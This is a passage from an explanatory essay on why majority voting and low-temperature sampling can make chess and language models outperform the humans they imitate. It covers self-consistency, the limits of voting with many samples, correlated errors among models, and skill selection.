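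Some of the weakest Maia's lead over the players it imitates may come from the choice of training data rather than from voting. When testing the models, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded the fastest games and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, and they built their training sets in a similar way. The models therefore learned from moves that players had time to think about, while the players' ratings also reflect moves they rushed.

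Allie's results are hard to compare with ChessFormer's because Allie is asked to play at a given rating. Allie also learned from players of every level, so it had no rating cap to exceed, and its results show the effect of greedy decoding but not transcendence. ChessFormer receives no ratings, but its input includes all the moves so far, so good moves might lead it to predict what the better players in its data would do. That could raise its play towards the cap, but it would not by itself take ChessFormer 1000 hundreds of points past it.

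Illegal moves probably explain little of the advantage of low temperatures. A network is more likely to write an illegal move at higher temperatures, but Zhang and colleagues gave ChessFormer five tries at each move and counted the game as lost only if all five failed. Even if each try had an independent one-in-five chance of being illegal, all five would fail only once in 3,125 moves, or in about 1% of games. The risk is higher in unusual positions, where a network that has tracked a piece's position incorrectly may repeat the same kind of error.

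At a temperature of 0.001, a network almost always picks the same move in all five tries, so an illegal first choice usually loses the game. The rule therefore probably put the low-temperature networks at a disadvantage, and their ratings might have been slightly higher if the networks had chosen only among legal moves, as in Badanin's matches.

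## Voting over a language model's sampled answers

ChessFormer writes a move such as "Nf3" one character at a time. A low temperature favours the most likely character at each step, which doesn't always produce the most common move. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because a solution to a maths question can run to hundreds of tokens, but voting on complete answers avoids it.

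### Why greedy decoding can miss the most common answer

Suppose a language model solves a problem in two steps. When it samples at a temperature of 1, 40% of its solutions start with a diagram and reach answer X. The other 60% start with an equation and split evenly between answers Y and Z. X is the most common answer, with 40% against 30% each for Y and Z. But greedy decoding chooses the first step before it reaches an answer, so it starts with the equation, which is more likely, and ends at Y or Z. If we instead sample many complete solutions and count the answers, X gets the most votes.

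Lowering the temperature makes X less likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60–40 split at the first step becomes 69–31, so X's probability falls from 40% to 31%. At 0.1, it falls below 2%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains that the temperature formula adjusts each token's probability regardless of how that token affects what comes next.

The same thing can happen within a single chess move. Suppose that in some position 35% of players move a pawn to e4, 25% move a knight to f3, 20% move the other knight to c3, and the rest move a bishop. In standard notation, knight moves start with "N" and pawn moves start with the letter of the pawn's column, so the most likely first character is "N", at 45%, while "e" has only 35%. With greedy decoding, the model writes "N" and then "f3", even though e4 is the most common move.

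Sampling from ChessFormer at a temperature near zero amounts to a vote on each character, which only approximates a vote on moves. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the two votes would choose different moves. Maia doesn't have this problem, because it gives a probability to each complete move.

One remedy is to apply the temperature formula to complete solutions. In the example with X, Y and Z, a temperature of 0.5 would raise X from 40% to 47%. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a similar example with two-token solutions. Applying the formula to each token gives the solutions with an uncertain second token 30.8% of the probability, while applying it to complete solutions gives them 21.3%.

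Nobody can list every possible solution, so this method needs an approximation. *Reasoning with Sampling* describes one that repeatedly rewrites a solution from a random point onwards and tends to keep the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. On several benchmarks, its results came close to those of reinforcement learning. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* found that such methods do not sample accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

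The most probable text may not contain the most common answer, because many different texts can end in the same answer. Suppose a model has ten ways of writing a solution that ends in 25, each with a probability of 5%, and one way of writing a solution that ends in 40, with a probability of 15%. The most probable single text ends in 40, but about half of all samples end in 25. To find the most common answer, we have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that end in each answer, and counting the answers in a large sample estimates these totals.

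### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. They gave the model a prompt with a few worked examples (eight for arithmetic) so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. The model then wrote 40 separate solutions to a new problem, sampling every token. For arithmetic problems, a program picked out the number after the words "The answer is" in each solution, and the most frequent number became the final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

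In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another worked out that the second stop was at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree more often than wrong ones, because a problem usually has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. When wrong answers are spread out in this way, a plurality vote can succeed even if most voters are wrong.

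The vote is useful only if the solutions differ. At a temperature of zero, all 40 would be identical and the vote would return the greedy answer. At a very high temperature, the model would make so many mistakes that few solutions would reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7.

Temperature never changes which option is most likely in a single choice, but it can change which final answer is most likely when a solution takes several steps. In the example with X, Y and Z, a temperature of 0.7 gives X 36% and the other two 32% each, so X wins a vote over many samples. At 0.5, X has 31% and the others have 35% each, so X loses such a vote, and taking more samples doesn't help. The switch happens just below 0.6. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that their results depended little on the exact temperature.

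The table shows some of the original results. The school maths problems come from the GSM8K benchmark, and the yes-or-no questions come from StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning.

| Model | School maths, greedy decoding | School maths, vote of 40 | Yes-or-no questions, greedy decoding | Yes-or-no questions, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
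| PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 (a version trained on code) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Every model gained more on the maths problems than on the yes-or-no questions. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off quickly, with five or ten samples usually giving most of the gain.

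"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" compares voting with other methods, and the results suggest that the gain came from counting answers rather than from finding more probable texts. Beam search looks for a probable complete text by developing several partial solutions at once. On a set of algebra problems, UL2's accuracy fell from 23.6% to 16.1% as the search widened from one partial solution to ten, while a vote among ten samples reached 25.3%.

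The researchers also tried weighting each of PaLM's votes by the probability it assigned to the full solution. This got 59.9% of the school maths problems right, compared with 74.4% for a simple count. Longer solutions have far lower probabilities, so a few short ones presumably outweighed all the others. Correcting for length raised the weighted vote to 74.1%. The weights then made little difference because PaLM had assigned its right and wrong solutions nearly equal probabilities per token.

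### What the vote averages

The 40 solutions all come from one model, not from 40 people. If the model perfectly imitated the solutions of many people, a large vote among samples at a temperature of 1 would find those people's most common answer. But real language models make mistakes of their own, and most receive further training after imitation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, cite evidence that this further training concentrates a model's answers on the most common one.

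A large vote reliably removes the errors that random sampling introduces, such as an occasional slip in multiplication. It removes human errors only to the extent that the model has learned to spread them over different answers. In this respect the samples resemble Jiang and colleagues' Go teams made of copies of one program.

Much of the randomness seems to enter during the reasoning, before the model states its answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had the small language model Qwen2.5-7B answer multiple-choice science questions 64 times each. Even when a solution ended in an option other than the most common one, the model typically gave the option it chose more than 700 million times the probability of the next most likely. The reasoning had in effect already determined the answer, so lowering the temperature only for the last token would change almost nothing.

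Zhang and colleagues extended their chess work to language by testing several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion weights, on SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered at several temperatures. The researchers scored the answers by exact wording, by word overlap with the correct answer, and by asking another language model whether the meaning matched. Scores improved at lower temperatures, which Zhang and colleagues see as support for their chess findings.

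The test shows that a low temperature removes errors outside chess, but it is weak evidence that the models removed human errors. The researchers compared each model with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text. If a model trained on flawless writing sometimes sampled an unsuitable word at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature would improve it too. The chess experiment allowed a comparison with the demonstrators because their ratings were capped.

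The original self-consistency results have the same limitation. They compare a vote with greedy decoding by the same model, so they show that a model's most common answer is often better than its greedy answer, but not that either is better than an answer from the best person the model learned from.

### The limit with many samples

In the long run, drawing more samples makes self-consistency more accurate on problems where the model's most common answer is correct, but more likely to choose a wrong answer on the others. However, the method is often described as only getting better with more samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, states that accuracy "improves monotonically" with their number.

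Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of majority voting on a benchmark tends to the share of problems whose mode is correct. With more samples, the observed share of each answer approaches its true probability under the model, so the vote becomes more likely to pick the mode. Accuracy on a single problem therefore tends to 100% if the mode is correct and to zero if it is not. Taking more samples cannot raise the limit for the whole benchmark, which they call the modal ceiling. Dufour and colleagues note that their bound on how often a vote misses the mode also applies to self-consistency.

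Bay and Yearick also analysed published collections of sampled solutions to measure the gap between the limit and what a model can sometimes do. The table compares the accuracy of a single sample, the accuracy of the vote, and the share of problems with at least one correct sample. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Problems and model | Samples per problem | One sample | Vote | At least one sample correct |
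|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, majority voting had nearly reached 45% accuracy by about 64 samples and barely improved after that. For another 43% of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but gave some other answer more often. Voting gets these problems wrong, but someone who could recognise a correct solution could pick it out of the samples.

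The MATH-500 results also show how much the vote depends on wrong answers being scattered. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. The other 25 percentage points of the vote's accuracy came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where the right answer was still more common than any single wrong one.

The accuracy of a vote therefore depends on how much the wrong answers agree with each other, as well as on how often the model is right. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which 12 of a model's stored answers to a question are wrong. The expected accuracy of a vote is 20.5% if all 12 are the same and 97.8% if they are all different.

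### Accuracy that rises and then falls

On most benchmarks, the model's most common answer is correct for some problems and wrong for others. Accuracy on these two groups changes at different speeds as we add votes. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers per question, where the model is right 90% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 30%. The table shows the accuracy for different numbers of votes.

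| Votes | Accuracy on the easy questions | Accuracy on the hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 78.5% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 24.7% | 77.4% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2.1% | 70.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and barely improves after five samples. Accuracy on the hard questions falls slowly, because a correct answer that the model gives 40% of the time still wins many votes by luck when there are few samples. Overall accuracy therefore peaks at five samples and then falls, ending below its starting point.

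A formula makes the difference in speed exact. If a model is right with probability q on a question with two options, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes its accuracy by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The last factor is positive if the model is usually right and negative if it is usually wrong, so it decides whether the extra votes help. The middle factor shrinks with every pair of votes, and it shrinks most slowly when q is close to one half. Going from five votes to seven adds 0.6 percentage points on the easy questions and takes away 2.8 on the hard ones. Although there are more than twice as many easy questions, the loss now outweighs the gain.

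In another of Liu's examples, with a different mixture of questions, accuracy starts at 75%, falls to about 74% at five votes, and eventually rises to 79%. Liu proves that the accuracies at any fixed set of vote sizes can't, in general, determine the limit, because questions the model gets right almost exactly half the time may take an enormous number of votes to settle. A small trial can therefore overestimate or underestimate the eventual accuracy.

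In practice, the accuracy of a vote can also rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Liu cites work from 2024 in which this happened when Lingjiao Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice physics questions.

### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna measured how often voting hurts accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. He sampled two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, 64 times per question at a temperature of 0.7. A majority vote over the 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

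Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because losses are usually smaller than gains. If a model is right 10% of the time on a question, voting can lower its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If it is right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 60 points. In the experiment, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

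The finding that voting hurts on most questions is less alarming than it sounds, because voting hurts where the most common answer is wrong, and the vote gets only about a third of this test right. Average accuracy matters more to somebody deciding whether to use the method, and it improved only a little for 64 times the computation. On the 151 questions Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the results, Qwen's average was 31.8% with one sample and the same with 64.

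Knowing in advance which questions suit voting would help. Bahuguna estimated that picking the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, would raise accuracy to about 49% for Qwen and 44% for Llama. Part of that improvement is an artefact of using the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score the result, but Bahuguna still expects a gain of at least 10 percentage points over a single sample.

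On the science questions, how strongly the samples agreed was a poor guide to whether their answer was right, although Wang and colleagues had found that agreement was closely related to accuracy on school maths problems. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below the 30.4% it achieved on the questions where its samples agreed least. A rule that accepted an answer if at least six of the first eight samples agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64 samples, did no better than always using 64.

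Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, explain when agreement can be trusted. Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether they are right. Suppose we know that no wrong answer accounts for more than half of the model's errors on a question. Then no wrong answer can have more than 50% of the total probability, so any answer above 50% must be correct. If no wrong answer accounts for more than a third of the errors, the threshold falls to a third. If one wrong answer can account for all the errors, no amount of agreement guarantees that an answer is correct.

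In tests of three models that answer questions about charts, when the most common answer was wrong, it typically accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of the errors, so only strong agreement would have been a reliable sign of a correct answer. We can measure this share only on questions with known answers, and it may be different on new ones. Bahuguna's results suggest that the share is higher on GPQA Diamond, where the wrong options were designed to be plausible.

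### Overriding the vote

Taking more samples doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, so several methods try to replace the winning answer with a better one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) compares some of these methods on 150 competition maths problems, using three open models that write long reasoning before answering (R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B). On average, a vote among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one sample had the correct answer in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method for choosing among the samples would have left most of the errors in place.

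Ma and Zhang collected eight additional answers to each problem and replaced the winner of the vote only if enough of these agreed on a different answer. The additional answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, or from a different model. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the eight additional answers | At least 5 agree | At least 6 agree | At least 7 agree | All 8 agree |
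|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs written by the same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Sampling eight more answers from the same model made almost no difference, as the modal limit predicts. The new answers come from the same distribution as the first 16, so they tend to favour the same answer. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer only 4.5% of the time. At least five gave the original wrong answer 31% of the time, and in most other cases the eight were too divided to support any answer.

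Programs helped more, although the same model wrote them. When the rule required six of the eight to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A program can search thousands of cases without an arithmetic slip, so running it can produce answers that the model rarely reaches by reasoning. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang compared running the model's programs with asking the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while the predictions never changed the vote. This suggests that the benefit came from running the programs, not just writing them, but the vote changed on only five different problems.

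The largest gains came from letting a more accurate model override the vote, but using that model alone worked at least as well. A vote among 16 answers from R1-8B was right 69.6% of the time. Letting Qwen3-30B override that vote whenever five of its eight answers agreed raised this to 83.6%. A simple vote among the same eight Qwen3-30B answers was right 84.0% of the time.

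## When most demonstrators make the same mistake

How much people gain from a vote depends on both how often they are right and whether they go wrong on the same questions. The table compares four large groups answering questions with two possible answers.

| How the group errs | One person is right | A large vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slips on a random 10% of occasions | 90% | nearly 100% |
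| Everyone gets the same 10% of questions wrong | 90% | 90% |
| 60% of people share a mistake on a fifth of the questions, and nobody errs elsewhere | 88% | 80% |
| The same, but only 40% share the mistake | 92% | 100% |

In the first group, even eleven voters reach the right decision 99.97% of the time, because the vote is wrong only if at least six of them make a mistake on the same question. In the second, every voter gives the same answer, so a million voters are no more accurate than one. In the third, voting lowers accuracy, because on a fifth of the questions only 40% of people give the right answer, and the vote gets all of those questions wrong. The fourth group's members are only four percentage points more accurate than the third's, but its vote is right 20 points more often.

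An imitator trained on the third group would get worse as its temperature fell. It would be right 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 86% at 0.5 and 80% near zero.

### Shared errors in a trained imitator

Voters' errors are correlated if one person's mistake on a question makes another person more likely to be wrong too. An imitator has no separate voters to compare, so correlated errors matter for it only in situations where the most common action is wrong. At a temperature near zero, it makes the mistake almost every time in those situations. Self-consistency with many samples has the same limit, because it also picks the most common answer.

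A wrong action can be the most common choice even when most people avoid it. Suppose 30% of players make the same bad move, and the other 70% split evenly among four equally good moves, at 17.5% each. The bad move wins the plurality vote, so a model that always plays the most likely move makes that mistake every time.

### How many independent votes a crowd is worth

A standard formula converts a number of correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let r be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Count each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and call the variance of a single vote v. Among n independent voters, the share of wrong votes has a variance of v/n. Correlation raises this to v × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n. A smaller group of independent voters would have the same variance if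 its size were

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r].

This is the effective number of votes, which approaches 1/r as n grows but never exceeds it. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth only about ten independent ones. Voting theorists have long studied this problem, and *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) examines it for juries and electorates.

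The effective number of votes does not predict accuracy. Over all the questions in the table above, the correlation between two people's errors is about 0.55 in the third group and 0.35 in the fourth, so however large the groups are, they are worth only about 1.8 and 2.9 independent votes. Yet the fourth group's vote is always right, whereas three independent voters would sometimes choose the wrong answer.

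The formula measures only how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question. In the fourth group that share is either zero or 40%, so it varies a lot but never reaches half. *Odds Law* proves the general rule for two options. If whatever the voters have in common never makes them more likely to be wrong than right, the majority in a large enough group is still right, and correlation only means that more voters are needed. Otherwise, some errors remain however many people vote.

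### Blunders that chess players share

We can use Maia's predictions to estimate how many chess blunders would remain after a vote. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time, compared with up to 53% for all moves. Maia plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, so it would have made the same blunder whenever it predicted one correctly.

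So about a quarter of the worst blunders are shared errors. This is a rough estimate, because Maia's most likely move is not always the one that most players would choose. Maia would have avoided each of the other blunders, though it might have made a different one instead.

Some shared mistakes disappear as players improve. In an example from the same team, a pawn move to b6 is tempting but wrong, and the Maia models predict that people stop playing it at a rating of around 1500. A model trained only on weaker players would still play it at a low temperature, and training on more games by similar players would not help. It would need games by players who have learned to avoid the move.

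Blunders also cluster in particular positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained networks to predict blunders, defined as moves that lower a player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Given only the board, one network predicted whether an individual player was about to blunder with 67.7% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A similar network reached 75.3% when predicting whether more than 10% of the people who had faced a common position had blundered in it, and a larger one reached 76.9%.

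These results show that blunders are correlated across players, since the board would contain no information about purely random slips. But they don't show that a vote fails, because a vote would usually still find a good move in a position where 10% of players blunder.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied chess positions with six pieces or fewer. Computers have solved these positions, so we know for certain whether a move threw away a win or a draw. Across millions of decisions from fast internet games, blunders depended more on the position than on the player. Players rated 1800 blundered more often than players rated 1200 when the share of legal moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points higher in the stronger players' positions.

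They also found several common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In their examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so nobody had a reason to give up the win on purpose. Perhaps improving players learn a rule of thumb that fails there. Whatever the cause, a model trained on better players could do worse in such positions. However, players can blunder more often as they improve without the blunder becoming the most common move, so a majority vote might still avoid it.

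### Errors that language models share

Drawing many samples from one language model can't correct an answer the model usually gets wrong. Letting different models vote can help, but only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares how 71 models on one leaderboard answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

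Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulated vote where the models erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

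The newest models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. The table shows their results on 400 pairs.

| Models voting | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
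| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those eight and three Gemini models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been. Adding the Gemini models and the five weaker ones more than doubled the effective number of votes but lowered the majority's accuracy. An added model helps only if its new errors don't outweigh the new information it provides.

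Some of the correlation among strong models may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and three good models all give the right answer, they appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among their weaker models. But faulty labels would make up a larger share of the apparent errors if a model were 92% accurate.

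Voting can look worse than it is when we compare it only with the best voter. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%. The researchers conclude from this that majority voting does not help. But the models averaged about 75%, so the vote beat a typical model by roughly ten percentage points and would have been useful to someone who did not know which model was best. Shared errors still lowered the vote's accuracy a great deal, since at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

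Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how many errors would remain in an unlimited vote. In their model, each voter's judgement combines a component that all voters share with one that is the voter's own. Voting averages out the individual components but leaves the shared one. If each voter is right with probability p, and the judgements have a correlation of ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

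Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This ρ describes the underlying judgements, so it differs from the correlation r between right and wrong votes.

They estimated the correlation ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked facts, maths solutions, code and common misconceptions. Between open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. If each model is right 80% of the time, the formula then implies that a majority vote of infinitely many such models would still be wrong about 14% of the time, removing less than a third of a single model's mistakes. When the same model voted repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than one vote. This doesn't contradict the gains from self-consistency, which come from sampling different lines of reasoning,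 because the models here gave only a verdict.

People seem to share fewer errors than language models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models forecasting events, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the 1/r rule, even a huge crowd of such people would be worth only three to ten independent votes. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. But that study treated the annotators' most common answer as correct, so it didn't count their shared mistakes as errors, which biases the comparison in favour of people.

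### Giving better voters more weight

One remedy is to give more weight to the votes of more accurate people. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a choice between two options. If voters err independently and both options are equally likely at the outset, a vote from somebody who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of their choice by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each vote should have a weight of log[p/(1 − p)].

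A voter who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of about 2.2 (using natural logarithms). One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.4. In a group with one 90% voter and two 60% voters, the stronger voter always decides, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under a simple majority. Six of the weaker voters would have to agree to overrule the stronger one. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other option.

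These weights help with shared errors only if the same people are right each time. Suppose the same 60% of people in the first table's third group make every shared mistake. The other 40% are then always right, and the weighted vote always follows them. But if the mistaken 60% are different people on each question, each person is right 88% of the time, all the weights are equal, and the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

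The second case seems closer to what happens with language models. When Kohli weighted each of the nine models by how often it was right, the vote's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time, so there was little reason to favour any of them.

An ordinary imitator can't use these weights, because its training data, unlike the eye doctors' grades, don't show who gave which answer.

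### The surprisingly popular answer

When only a minority knows the right answer, its members often know that most people will answer differently. Dražen Prelec and colleagues used this in a voting rule they published in 2017. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it comes second in the vote.

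In the museum example, 70 of 100 passers-by give directions to the old building, and 30 know that the museum has moved. Those who haven't heard about the move expect little disagreement, and might predict that 95% will name the old building. Those who know realise that many people have missed the news, and might predict 70%. The average prediction is then 87.5% for the old building and 12.5% for the new one. Since 30% actually name the new building, more than predicted, it is the surprisingly popular answer, and the visitor goes to the right place.

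The rule can therefore correct a shared error without anyone identifying the experts. It works only if some people know the answer and also have a fair idea of what everyone else believes. If all 100 passers-by had missed the news, the rule would fail like any other vote.

It also needs people's predictions of how others will answer, which most training data lack. A chess record contains the move a player chose but not the move that player expected others to choose. Written text sometimes contains both, as when somebody corrects what they call a common misconception. A language model could learn from such remarks, but taking its most probable answer doesn't compare an answer's popularity with its expected popularity.

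### People who write about what they know

The third remedy depends on who contributes most of the data, so the voting rule can stay the same. Suppose that ten lawyers in a town of 100 people know the answer to a legal question, and the other 90 people all believe the same myth. If everyone writes about it equally often, the myth makes up 90% of the text. If each lawyer writes about it twenty times as often as each of the others, there are 200 correct statements and 90 wrong ones, so the right answer makes up 69% of the text. It then becomes the imitator's most likely answer, because the imitator learns from how often each answer is written, regardless of how many people believe it.

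The imitator gives the right answer 69% of the time even at a temperature of 1. Proposition 1, which rules out transcendence at that temperature, doesn't apply when each demonstrator's share of the data varies by subject. Sampling still picks a demonstrator at random, but is more likely to pick one who knows the answer.

If a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each scores 60% on a test split equally between the two fields. If both write equally about everything, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. If each instead writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, so it outperforms both of them without any voting.

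Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for it with two demonstrators, a and b. In situation x, let qₐ(x) and q_b(x) be the rewards they would expect to earn, and let sₐ(x) and s_b(x) be their shares of the training data. An imitator that samples from the mixture can beat both of them only if the average of

[qₐ(x) − q_b(x)] × [sₐ(x) − s_b(x)]

over the test situations is positive. In other words, each person must tend to contribute more where they are the better of the two.

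The proof starts from the imitator's expected reward in each situation, which is sₐqₐ + s_bq_b. Since the two shares add up to one, the imitator's advantage over a is s_b × (q_b − qₐ), and its advantage over b is sₐ × (qₐ − q_b). For the imitator to beat both, each advantage must be positive on average. The two advantages add up to the product in the theorem, so that product must also be positive on average.

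The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time on every question and writes 90% of the text, while the other is right 10% of the time. The average product is positive (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), but the imitator is right only 82% of the time, which is worse than the better person. The theorem also implies that if people who believe a myth write about it more than those who know better, the imitator can't beat both groups by sampling, because the product is negative.

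Abreu and colleagues tested skill selection with the fictional facts they had used to test voting, now divided into 5,000 topics. Each simulated person knew 1% of the facts in one set of runs and 10% in another, and was better informed on some topics than on others. The researchers also varied how closely people kept to the topics they knew. At the strictest setting, a person mentioned a fact with a probability equal to their accuracy on its topic. At the loosest, they also mentioned a fifth of the facts on topics they knew nothing about.

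With enough people, the model completed nearly all the facts correctly, even when each person knew only 1% of them. Accuracy rose as people stuck more closely to what they knew. The number of people matters partly because somebody has to know each fact. If 100 people each know a random 1% of the facts, about 37% of the facts are unknown to all of them. With 500 people, less than 1% are.

However, the experiment doesn't show that specialists can overcome a shared misconception. As in the voting experiment, the false beliefs were random and the model seems to have used greedy decoding. If each person knew 1% of the topics perfectly and nothing about the rest, only about 5% of the statements about a given fact would be true at the loosest setting. A model sampling at a temperature of 1 would then be right about 5% of the time, five times as often as any one person. Near-perfect accuracy at that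 setting would also require a vote. If all the false statements about a fact had agreed with one another, greedy decoding would have chosen the false answer.

Chess players may specialise in a similar way. Someone who has studied an opening presumably plays it more often than someone who hasn't, so the games that reach its main positions come disproportionately from people who know what to do there. A model trained on those games could play the opening better than most of its demonstrators on average, even at temperature 1. This advantage would fade in the middlegame, where players have much less control over the positions they face.

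## How far voting can take a model beyond its demonstrators

A vote on a single decision returns something many people would have done. When ChessFormer avoids a blunder, it usually plays a move plenty of weak players would also have found. On a single decision, then, voting makes a model steadier than its demonstrators but generally doesn't let it do anything they couldn't, though it can when a task consists of many decisions.

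### From one decision to a whole task

Suppose a game has five critical moments, each with two options, and a player has a 70% chance of choosing correctly at each. If the choices are independent, the player gets all five right with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. If eleven such players vote at each moment, the majority is right 92% of the time at each one and gets all five right 67% of the time. With 101 players, the majority almost always gets all five right.

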